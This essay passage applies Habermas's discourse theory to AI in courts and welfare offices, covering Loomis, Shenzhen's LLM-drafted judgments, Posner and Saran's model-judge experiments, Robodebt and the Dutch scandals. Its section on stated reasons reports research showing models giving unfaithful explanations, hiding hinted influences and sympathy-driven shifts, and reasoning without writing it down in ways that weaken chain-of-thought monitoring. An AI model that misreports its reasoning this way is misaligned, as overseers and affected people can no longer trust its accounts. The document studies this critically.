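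Checking the entries would not have helped Loomis much. Suppose the program counted an arrest at sixteen more heavily than a recent burglary. A defendant could confirm that both entries were accurate and never learn about the weighting, which is what he would want to dispute. A judge who is warned that nobody has validated the tool locally knows to be careful, but even with the warning, neither that judge nor an appeal court knows whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

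equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the developer's own account of the case, stresses that other independent factors supported the scores, so that they did not determine the outcome. This defence is awkward. If the other factors were enough to justify the sentence, the trial court had no need of the scores. If the scores made the court more confident, they made a difference, and Loomis should have been able to argue with them.

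Publishing the formula would have removed much of the difficulty, but not all of it. The questionnaire might have missed something in Loomis's life that set him apart from people with similar records. The judge could still hear about it, but only if the judge was still willing to listen after seeing the score.

### Reasons written after the decision

Courts in Shenzhen, China, use an LLM to write judgments. Liu and Li (2025) report in *How do judges use large language models?* that the judge usually makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. The system also analyses the facts and retrieves precedents, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025 (about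 three every working day), 249 more than the year before.

A judge of China's highest court has insisted that humans must make final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). Shenzhen meets this condition because the judge decides before the model writes anything. This sequence also has an advantage, since the model cannot influence a judge who has already decided.

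Writing reasons also helps a judge test a decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they set out to justify the result they favour, find that the law does not support it, and change the result. A model removes this obstacle by supplying fluent reasons for whatever the judge decided. John Liu remarks in the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He and Li predict that using models this way will reinforce judges' prior beliefs and so amplify their errors. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is large.

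A court could also use the model's fluency to challenge the judge's decision. Before the judge signs, the model could draft the best judgment for the losing side, and the judge would have to say what is wrong with it. This would take a few extra minutes and restore some of the resistance judges used to meet when drafting.

Hendrickx examines how such tools affect judges' duty to give reasons for their rulings, which in her account serves transparency, accountability and legitimacy. She finds that generative AI can both strengthen and weaken the legitimacy of judicial decisions. One of her examples is an Indian judge who used ChatGPT to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. She considers a more robust duty to state reasons as a remedy, but admits its limits. One version would require judges to say what they asked a model and what they took from its answer. The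 accused man would then have known where to direct his objections, though he would have learned very little if the judge had only confirmed that a human checked the text.

### Could a model decide the case?

If a model made the decision itself, all of the requirements would be at stake. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war-crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A military commander had supplied forces that went on to commit atrocities, and the legal question was whether conviction required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that supported conviction, and others received one that supported acquittal. The commander also seemed remorseful in some versions and contemptuous of the tribunal in others, although by law only the precedent should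 have affected the decision.

When the precedent supported the conviction of the remorseful commander, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, whereas only about 40% of the judges did. Law students who had done the same exercise behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran call this style formalism, which means following legal rules and disregarding everything else. They then told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, who lets moral and policy considerations count. It wrote about the realities of modern warfare but still upheld the conviction. When they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges' in twelve of fourteen trials.

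Newer models have been stricter still. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A woman suffered injuries worth $750,000 in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Nebraska law, which would let her recover the full amount, and Kansas law, which capped damages at $250,000. Some participants sat as judges in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both driver and passenger lived. GPT-5 gave the answer the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it. The human judges gave that answer 52% of the time.

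Whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on whether it was applying Wyoming's rule or South Dakota's standard. Under Wyoming's rule, a judge who chooses Nebraska law to spare an injured woman the cap has reopened the question of whether the cap is justified. Habermas would leave that question to the legislature, so GPT-5 did what he asks of a court. South Dakota's standard requires the judge to consider, among other things, where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard allows only one answer. They quote a judge who chose Kansas law after listing the hospital treatment, the car rental and an inherited property there, which is close to what Günther has in mind. GPT-5 may have weighed such facts too, and the GPT-5 opinion they print mentions that the accident happened in Kansas, but counting matching answers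 doesn't measure how well it weighed them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences varied much less. This consistency is an advantage, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, but it doesn't help a defendant whose case has an unusual feature that the model misses every time. None of these experiments was designed to test what happens when a case contains something the rule-makers never thought of, which is when Günther thinks application discourse is needed.

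Suppose, though, that a model got even those cases right. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who works out the best interpretation of the law alone. Habermas criticised this approach as monological, or conducted by one mind. Interpreting the law is in his view a shared undertaking, in which judges need other people's objections to find their own mistakes. A model that decides from the file without hearing anyone would be Hercules in software, and the parties would have to take its superiority on trust. (Whether a model could take part in the argument, and give reasons of its own, is a separate question.)

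Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges. That seems compatible with the theory if the review is real. The claimant would need a chance to tell a judge about her partner for the first time, and the judge would need time to do more than confirm the AI's result.

### What an explanation is for

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that the kind of explanation a court owes a litigant depends on why she should be able to contest its decision. If the purpose is to correct errors, an explanation is useful only so far as it leads to better decisions. If letting her contest the decision also shows respect for her, she should be able to do so even when the outcome stays the same. They think a relational theory, in which litigants are social beings as well as bearers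 of rights, may best protect the ability to contest decisions, and they emphasise that an explanation has to work in practice.

Explanations of AI systems raise three practical choices. The first is whether an explanation describes the system in general or accounts for one particular output. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of cases, offers only the general kind, while INACIA in Brazil gives specific reasons for classifying a case as grounded in law or not. The second is whether the explanation is faithful to what the system did or only a plausible approximation. The third is that a court may have to choose between a system that people can interpret and one that is more accurate.

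Günther's account of application gives the claimant fairly definite answers to the first two questions. She needs a specific explanation, because her complaint is that her case differs from the others, and the explanation has to be faithful. If it cites gaps in her employment history when the new bank account actually raised her score, she will collect old payslips and not think to mention her partner.

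Choosing between interpretability and accuracy is harder. An opaque model that makes fewer mistakes spares some people a wrongful refusal, so they would have good reason to want it. But its accuracy is an average over past cases, and a person whose situation is new can rely only on argument. This favours the interpretable system wherever the output could decide a case, unless that system is much less accurate. European law grants some rights to an explanation but does not settle these choices.

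### Do human judges hide their motives too?

Defenders of judicial AI can reply that all this holds machines to a standard that judges do not meet, and they have good evidence. Sympathy seems to have swayed the judges in the war-crimes experiment, yet none of them mentioned it, and three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite outcome from the one they chose. The judges had only an hour, however. In the accident case, 31% of the judges applied the damages cap, when 46% should have under the designers' reading of the law. Most of the opinions did not mention what the cap would cost the injured woman.

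For Habermas, a court's published reasons must support the outcome, but they need not accurately describe what moved the judge. An appeal court can examine the reasons without knowing the judge's psychology. The Shenzhen judgments are therefore not objectionable merely because the reasons came after the decision. Loomis faced a different problem, because the trial court openly cited his score as a ground for the sentence and nobody in the courtroom could examine how the program had calculated it.

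Hidden motives are still a defect, as damages caps show. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down such caps, according to Posner and Saran, and Kansas's own court did so in 2019. These courts gave constitutional reasons, which lawyers and legislators could then attack. A judge who quietly chooses Nebraska law to avoid the cap may have the same sense of justice, but gives the other side nothing to answer. The reply therefore gives good reason to demand more candour from judges, but little reason to add a second source of influence that the parties cannot examine.

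Models could be easier to check than judges in one respect. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes conviction as a legal scholar, its answers varied with how sympathetic the defendant was, but this never appeared in its explanations. They found this by rerunning the case with a different defendant. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first hearing. A court that used a model could run the test for any litigant who asked, changing the nationality or the date of the bank account and giving the litigant both results. Someone would have to guess which fact to change, so the test would miss some influences. Even so, Loomis would have learned more from it than from the warnings the court ordered.

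## Can an AI system give reasons and take part in discussion?

Suppose the department puts an LLM chatbot on its website, and the claimant asks it why she did not get her advance. It replies that people who have just opened a bank account are more likely to commit fraud. She explains about her partner. The chatbot apologises, agrees that she had a good reason to open the account and suggests she ask for a review. This seems a better conversation than the one she had with the agent.

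Habermas left no systematic account of conversations between people and chatbots. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) derives one from Habermas's theory and concludes that even a fluent chatbot is not a communicative agent.

### Performance without agency

The argument has five steps:

1. Each validity claim depends on a relation between the speaker and a world. Claims to truth refer to the objective world, claims to rightness to the social world that speakers share, and claims to sincerity to the speaker's inner world.
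2. An LLM has none of these relations. It has no experience of the objective world, it is not a peer in the social world, and it has no inner states.
3. It therefore cannot raise or contest validity claims as its users do. Any claims in its text derive from the people who wrote its training data.
4. A communicative agent must also be able to change course because it has understood a reason, and to question the norms it follows. Developers set an LLM's norms from outside.
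5. An LLM therefore gives a communicative performance without full communicative competence, and does not act communicatively.

Monti adapts the contrast between performance and competence from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language on a given occasion.

The claim about truth is the weakest part of Monti's argument. Most of what the human agent knows about the claimant comes from records on a screen, and a chatbot connected to the same records is about as close to the facts. A bank statement could prove either of them wrong. Monti might answer that the agent knows from experience why someone would need an account in a hurry. That should help the agent see which facts matter, but a statement about the date of an account is true or false regardless of who makes it.

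Monti's argument is stronger on rightness. The agent and the claimant live under the same rules, and each can ask the other to justify them, whereas the chatbot will never need an advance or pay tax towards one. Under the discourse principle, a rule is valid only if everyone possibly affected could agree to it, so a model's agreement to a fraud rule doesn't count unless the model turns out to have interests of its own. The model can still produce a good objection to the rule. A visitor from a country without such benefits could too, and having nothing to gain would not be a reason to dismiss the visitor's objection.

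Monti asserts that LLMs have no inner states, but nobody has a reliable test for such states. His argument about sincerity does not need this assumption, because people judge sincerity by conduct. An agent who apologised to the claimant and then refused the next woman in her position on the same ground would look insincere. The chatbot may well do the same, because its apology does not commit it to any later action.

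The premise about questioning norms is also too strong. Monti's example is a chatbot whose developers have banned certain words, so that it cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. Current chatbots can write a decent case against their own restrictions if asked, and the agent cannot rewrite the fraud rule either. But an agent whom the claimant has persuaded can raise the point with a manager, remember it with the next claimant or even resign. If she persuades the chatbot, the effect normally ends with the conversation. The department could collect such conversations and have staff act on them, but then the staff, rather than the chatbot, would be responding to her reasons.

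Monti expects better explanations to narrow the gap without closing it. If a chatbot could show which training texts had most influenced a statement, its user would at least be treated as someone owed an explanation. So the argument is a good objection to treating a model as a party to an agreement, but a much weaker one to using what a model writes as an argument.

### The words people use for their needs

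Monti thinks chatbots can still do harm. People work out what they want in a language they share with others, and Habermas holds that they can revise the values behind that language only together. Monti adds the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, in which people step back from a desire and ask whether it is admirable or contemptible. To do this, they need a language with words for such distinctions. Chatbots now supply some of that language to very large numbers of people, though they have no desires of their own to assess.

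Suppose the department's chatbot answers everyone who mentions rent by asking about their "budgeting difficulties". A woman who came to say that the state owed her prompt help may leave thinking that she is bad with money. She would then no longer have a complaint to take to an advice charity or a newspaper, even though nobody had lied to her.

Monti borrows two terms to describe the danger. Value capture, from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, happens when an institution's explicit and usually simplified statement of a value takes over the thinking of someone whose own values were richer or still forming. Domination, in Philip Pettit's sense, is the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. Because this capacity can exist unused, the department might dominate claimants merely by being able to change the chatbot's wording overnight without answering to anyone.

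This part of Monti's argument is a forecast, and he offers no measurement of the effect. Some of the research he cites seems to point the other way. It finds that the values LLMs express are erratic and shift with context, so they would be unlikely to impose one vocabulary on a population. Monti answers that developers and expert users can easily steer such systems towards the perspective they want. One could also object that printed forms have long taught claimants official words for their troubles. But a campaigner can show a form in public and criticise it, whereas a chatbot words each conversation differently and perhaps only the department can see the pattern.

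### Can models reason at all?

People who say that a machine cannot really give reasons may mean that it cannot reason, that the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its output, or that it cannot answer for what it states. The evidence is different for each objection.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that computers do not understand what they process. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room and answering notes in Chinese by following an English rulebook. People outside think the person inside understands Chinese, but that person is only matching symbols. Avery (2026) retells the argument in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* while asking whether AI-written law can be as legitimate as law written by people.

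The general claim that machines cannot reason is false, because AI systems have written proofs of mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. Some of these proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A system that proves something new cannot have copied the proof from anyone. A defender of Searle's Chinese room argument can still say that the system understood nothing, but that is now a claim about inner experience and does not affect whether the proof is valid.

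Avery grants that in mathematics most people are content if the answers are correct, but suspects that law may be different. One difference is that Lean can verify each step of a proof, whereas no program can verify that catching a fraud justifies leaving someone without rent money for a fortnight. Linna and Linna (2025) conclude in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that existing techniques solve some narrow difficulties in legal reasoning but not the larger ones, especially where a task calls for discretion and transparent justification. Models have improved since then, so this conclusion may be out of date, but better models will not by themselves provide a way to check a value judgment.

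### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it. But when a chatbot tells the claimant that her new bank account counted against her, it is making a claim about how her case was decided, and that claim can be false.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this reasoning is faithful only if the information in the question reaches the answer through it. If the model can go straight from question to answer, the written reasoning may be a justification after the fact, even if it fits the answer well. Researchers can test for this by altering the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that reasoning to produce it.

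In other experiments, researchers add a hint to the question that suggests an answer. Models frequently adopt that answer without mentioning the hint, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Results vary considerably between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, though it covered only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

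Question difficulty seems to explain part of the variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes that try to read a model's answer from its internal activity while it is still writing. On easy recall questions, the probes could often read the final answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult multi-step questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. Backtracking in the text almost always occurred in responses where the probes also found a large internal shift.

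A routine benefit refusal probably resembles the easy questions more than the difficult ones. If so, the written reasoning is least informative in the cases that an office handles in large numbers. The problem may grow as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with better initial training on text can do more reasoning without writing it down.

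The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted how each one would judge a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the score is

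(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

which is the proportion of errors that the explanation removes. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error and scores 0.3. On 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations were also more informative than those that outside models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers.

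Monti's second premise is that LLMs have no equivalent of the consistency between words and conduct by which people judge sincerity. Mayne and colleagues have measured something close to it. The consistency is far from complete. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

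When the models predicted people's incomes, however, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Concealed bias was therefore not the main problem. The researchers think that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the most relevant facts. Even if no bias is being hidden, the claimant would still be arguing against the wrong reason.

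The department could test its chatbot's explanations before relying on them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which one changes the factor that a model's explanation gives as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. The explanation identifies which fact to change, so nobody has to guess. The same model can produce different answers and explanations from the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the department would have to repeat the test many times.

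A faithful explanation of a refusal may still not tell the claimant everything she needs to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers refusals where a separate set of rules makes the decision and an LLM only explains it. Suppose the rules exclude anyone with savings above a limit and anyone who has not proved their identity, and a claimant fails both tests. A letter that mentions only her savings is accurate, but if she shows that the savings figure is out of date and applies again, she will be refused again because she still has not proved her identity.

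How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the refusal letter claims. If the letter gives a legal ground, the applicant can test it without knowing anything about the model, just as an appeal court can test a judge's published reasons. If the letter states what raised her score, she has to rely on the statement being true, and nobody should send her a statement based only on the model's own account of itself.

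### Who answers for the decision?

Another objection is that a model cannot answer for what it states, which would apply even if its explanations were perfectly faithful. Avery takes this objection partly from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for whom due process means that one person hears another and responds to their arguments in good faith. In Avery's example, a woman contests a fine in a small-claims court, and a machine applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct written decision, but no one has listened to her, explained how her arguments counted or taken responsibility for the result. Another legal scholar, Joshua Davis, adds that people who impose legal judgments on others must be subject to the law, and thinks this requires consciousness.

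Answerability may not require consciousness. Like a chatbot, a government department has no first-person point of view, yet courts regularly hold departments responsible. They can do this because identifiable people have a duty to reply on the department's behalf, reopen its decisions and repair the damage. A chatbot could be part of an answerable institution, as a printed form is, provided somebody has a duty to deal with its mistakes. On its own, it could apologise to a claimant and perhaps reopen her file, but nobody could discipline it for carelessness or make it pay her compensation.

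### Does it matter who gives a reason?

The legal case against AI judges combines these objections. A judge has to establish the facts, partly by dealing with the people in the room, then apply the law to those facts and justify the result. An LLM can write text that looks like any of these steps, and even lawyers may not be able to tell the difference. But in a real judgment, the decision and its justification depend on each other. A judge may not reach a result that the law cannot justify, so she has to reason from the start in terms she can later defend. A system that has not reasoned this way can produce only something that looks like a judgment.

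On this view, techniques for explaining AI do not help much, because most of them let outsiders inspect the system, much as they might inspect a court file, whereas a judge must explain her decision herself. Discretion is a further difficulty, because where the law leaves several outcomes open, a judge must choose one and take responsibility for it. A model trained on past judgments tends to treat the differences between judges as noise and output the most likely result. The argument relies on the present idea of what a judge is, which a society could decide to change.

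The strongest reply is that a reason can be assessed regardless of who gives it. Suppose the claimant finds an unsigned note in the waiting room that says her advance falls under a different regulation. The agent cannot dismiss the point just because the note is unsigned. Habermas should agree, because in discourse only reasons may decide the outcome, and rejecting one because of its source would break that rule. The case against AI judges also looks partly circular, because the conclusion that machines do not reason legally follows from defining legal reasoning as what a judge goes through.

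The reply works only for reasons that the hearer can examine for herself. If someone tells the claimant "I have read your whole file" or "we will pay you on Friday", she has to rely on the speaker, and it matters a great deal who that is. A judgment contains statements of both kinds. Anyone can test its legal argument, but the parties have to trust the court when it says that it heard their evidence and gave it weight. A court can therefore consider a model's arguments on their merits and still need a person to make the judgment. (Using AI to mediate between citizens or to stand in for them is a different matter.)

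### Signing a machine's draft

That person might sign what a machine has written. Avery recounts that Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, found that the summary matched what he had been about to write, and put it in his judgment. Birss called ChatGPT "jolly useful". Avery describes people who make law this way as "adopters of reasons they did not fully originate". He considers whether signatures, votes and publicly stated reasons are enough to make law legitimate, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft, but leaves the question open.

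Judges have long signed passages their clerks drafted, so authorship alone can hardly be decisive. In Habermas's terms, a judge who signs a text vouches for its validity claims and has to be able to redeem them. She can therefore adopt a machine's reasons only if she could defend them herself. Birss seems to pass this test because, by his own account, he already knew the answer, whereas a judge new to the field would fail it even if she signed the same words.

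To vouch for the truth of a draft judgment that dismisses a claimant's case, a judge has to trace each statement of fact to the evidence. She also has to read the evidence for facts the draft leaves out, such as a violent partner, because checking every sentence in the draft would not reveal them.

To test the draft's claim to rightness, the judge can check for the difficulties that Linna and Linna describe for AI. She has to confirm that the draft uses the version of the rules in force when the claimant applied, and that no higher or more specific rule displaces them. If the draft quotes an earlier judgment, the passage should be part of the ground for that decision and not a remark in passing. She has to decide for herself what "reasonable steps" requires here. She must also apply the burden of proof. If the department has to prove that the claimant lied and its evidence is too weak, the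 claimant wins, however plausible the draft makes the department's story sound.

To vouch for the draft's sincerity, the judge should ask whether she would change the result if its main reason failed. If she would still dismiss the case on a ground the draft omits, the claimant will argue the wrong point on appeal. The judge has to make this check herself. A clerk can usually say why he cited a case, but a model asked the same question may give an explanation that has little to do with how it wrote the draft.

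Checking the draft takes time, and Linna and Linna warn that doing it by hand can use up whatever time the draft saved. Much of that time goes to reading the file and thinking about the law, which a careful judge would have had to do anyway. But an agent in the benefits office who had to send forty letters in an eight-hour day would have twelve minutes for each, including the time to read the file. She may also check less than she thinks. Avery cites research in which people tended to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and took less personal responsibility for them. The department would do better to send the claimant two sentences the agent had written herself, which she could honestly vouch for even with so little time.

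## What happens when agencies automate decisions without public discussion?

An official who writes her own letters to claimants can read their replies and change her mind. Several agencies have automated decisions in ways that left hardly anyone able to do this. Habermas's thesis about the colonisation of the lifeworld, from *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), offers an explanation for why administrations might drift towards such automation, though he wrote it long before public offices used risk scores.

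### How administration displaces argument

Habermas thought that money and power do damage when they take over activities such as raising children or holding a community together. Murphy (2020), in *Public sector accountability and the contradictions of the regulatory state*, gives the example of supervision in social work. Social workers used to judge difficult cases by talking them over with a supervisor. According to research Murphy cites, these meetings now focus more on time management and protocol, so social workers have fewer chances to check their judgment.

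Habermas himself used welfare law as an example of a law with two effects. It gives people a right to money they once had to beg for from relatives or a charity, which he counted as a real gain in freedom. But to administer that right, an office has to reduce a person's life to conditions it can record in a file, such as whether they are employed, whether they live with a partner, and whether their savings are above the limit. People then have to describe their troubles in those terms. The claimant's advance would help her live apart from a violent partner, but the file officials use to decide on it records when she opened her bank account and has no place for her reason for opening it.

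Gilbert's *Algorithmic culture and the colonization of life-worlds* (2018) extends the colonization thesis to algorithms. Gilbert finds two trends behind many current criticisms of them: the privatisation of communication and the particularisation of knowledge and experience. The article is theoretical, but it suggests a risk to look for in public agencies. If each person receives a separate letter with separate figures, people with the same complaint may never discover that they share it.

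### Robodebt

The Australian scheme Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded money back.

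Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat the student as having hidden $500 in each benefit fortnight, or $6,500 in total, and would reclaim the benefit the student would have lost by earning that much. The method works reliably only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the later Royal Commission, found that almost no recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

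Dividing by 26 does not require machine learning, and anyone who understood the method could have found the mistake by hand. The opacity of learned models therefore cannot be the whole problem with public automation.

Ministers authorised the scheme without being told how it would calculate debts. The Minister for Social Services let the department develop the proposal in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of that year's budget. The submission to the committee mentioned neither averaging nor advice from the Department of Social Services that using it this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the submission.

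Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia in a later government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who received a demand but never paid.

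Recipients could dispute a debt, but they had to prove it was wrong, and the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Someone might need payslips from a café that had since closed. Others could not respond at all because of disability or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, report that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors. Unpublished rulings do little to help other people with the same kind of debt, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions.

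By the end of 2016 the press was full of complaints about the scheme. The Ombudsman investigated, but another official intentionally misled the investigators, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The scheme ended only when the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security legislation. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year, and the government settled with the victims in 2020. In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

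### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to choose which benefit applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and part of it adjusted itself with experience. One of its factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The officials who handled a high-scoring application could not see what had raised the score.

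A committee of the lower house of parliament found that the authorities had never tested whether the factors were valid predictors (Tweede Kamer, *Blind voor mens en recht* ["Blind to people and the law"], 2024). The model kept selecting people of foreign origin, people on low incomes and single mothers.

Once the model selected a family, the authorities suspended the family's benefit and asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. A missing signature or a late contribution could leave parents with a large debt, payable at once. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the committee, quoted a mother who learned by letter that she owed €125,000. In all, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. As Amnesty International acknowledges, the model was only a small part of this, since harsh laws and rigid officials would have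 ruined many families without it.

Money steered these decisions, much as Habermas's thesis predicts. The tax authorities had to show that fraud detection recovered at least as much as it cost. Accepting a parent's explanation brought in no money, even if the explanation was true.

The Dutch had discussed benefit fraud for years and parliament passed the laws, which is awkward for a theory that relies on public discussion. The Tweede Kamer committee concluded that members of parliament and journalists had both pushed for tougher treatment. Habermas could reply that the people affected had little part in that debate, but he would need evidence other than the bad outcome to show that the debate was defective. In this case there is such evidence. Lawmakers approved heavier penalties despite critical advice from the Council of State, and they lost sight of the difference between deliberate fraud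 and a mistake on a form. A debate can therefore be long and public and still fail to expose a rule to the objections that matter.

Parents could appeal to the courts, but administrative judges tended to side with the authorities and paid little attention to how the decisions affected people. The scandal became public in 2018, a parliamentary committee set out the injustice in December 2020, and the government fell the following month. Victims told a later committee that they still wanted to know "why me?", but it could explain only how the policy had gone wrong, not why the authorities had picked out each of them.

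### SyRI

Another Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), had a firmer legal basis than Robodebt because Parliament wrote it into a statute that took effect in 2014. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities and agencies asked the minister to run a project in a particular area. A processor merged their records, which could include 17 categories of data, from tax and housing to debts and health insurance, and replaced names with codes. People received points for each risk indicator that applied to them. If someone's total reached a fixed threshold, analysts reviewed the case, and the minister could issue a report marking the person as worth investigating.

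The government kept the indicators secret, but the Tweede Kamer committee later published a ministry list from 2018. Someone who paid tax on three or more dogs scored 20 points, because keeping dogs is expensive and the money might come from undeclared work. Someone who had lived on social assistance for five years without claiming certain extra support scored 100. The officials who drew up the list noted that this person might have another income, or might be living in dire poverty without using the help available. A caseworker could find out which by asking, but the score was the same either way, so someone in desperate need could look like a prime suspect.

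Hardly anyone could object, because the law did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report existed. People could ask whether they were in the register, but they first had to suspect that they were. The State would not disclose the model even to the court, because it said citizens might adjust their behaviour. It maintained that SyRI was a simple decision tree, which the judges could not check. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning in practice, so its opacity came from a decision to keep it secret.

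A coalition of civil rights groups sued the State, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the judges held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared it not binding. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the State should use new technology for it, but found that nobody could verify whether this system struck a fair balance. They counted five projects under the legislation and noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. They did not say how many residents' data it had processed.

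### Why error and illegality are not enough

Robodebt was inaccurate, but that does not explain how the error lasted for four years while recipients, tribunals and journalists were pointing it out. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast it with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained the figures and let people correct them immediately, which limits the damage an error can do. Accuracy would not have been enough to justify SyRI either. Even if everyone it marked had committed fraud, people could not have known that beforehand, and anyone innocent would have had no stated case to answer.

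Illegality explains more of these failures, but not all of them. Although courts ruled against Robodebt and SyRI, the harshest rules in the childcare scandal came from parliament, and judges enforced them for years. The Australian parliament could also have legalized averaging, and the student would then have lawfully owed money for income that never existed. That rule would still fail the discourse principle, because benefit recipients would have no reason to accept a debt for wages they never earned, though they could accept having to return a real overpayment.

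The communicative account also connects the way an office treats one objection with its ability to notice that a rule is bad. When the student sends in payslips, they are evidence about one debt, and also evidence that averaging doesn't work for people with irregular earnings. Australian tribunals used such evidence to correct individual debts, but it did not change the rule. Lawyers had a right to be heard long before Habermas, and most of what went wrong in the individual cases offends against it. His theory adds that what people say at a hearing has to be able to reach those who make the rules. Several of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's recommendations point the same way, including consulting frontline staff and advocacy groups before changing the system, and opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts. (How such participation might have changed the design is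 a question of its own.)

The colonisation thesis fits these cases less well. It describes an impersonal process in which money and power gradually crowd out argument, whereas in Australia particular officials misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman. Habermas's concept of strategic action, which here depended on deception, describes their conduct better. Blaming the system would understate their responsibility. The Dutch committee similarly insisted that the events were not a force of nature and that people had sometimes prevented harm by speaking up.

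### Automation that people have reason to welcome

A claimant may still have good reason to prefer that a program, rather than a person, decide her benefit claim. If the program pays her based on her bank statements, she never has to tell a stranger about her partner. Automation that spares people intrusive questions can therefore serve what Habermas calls private autonomy.

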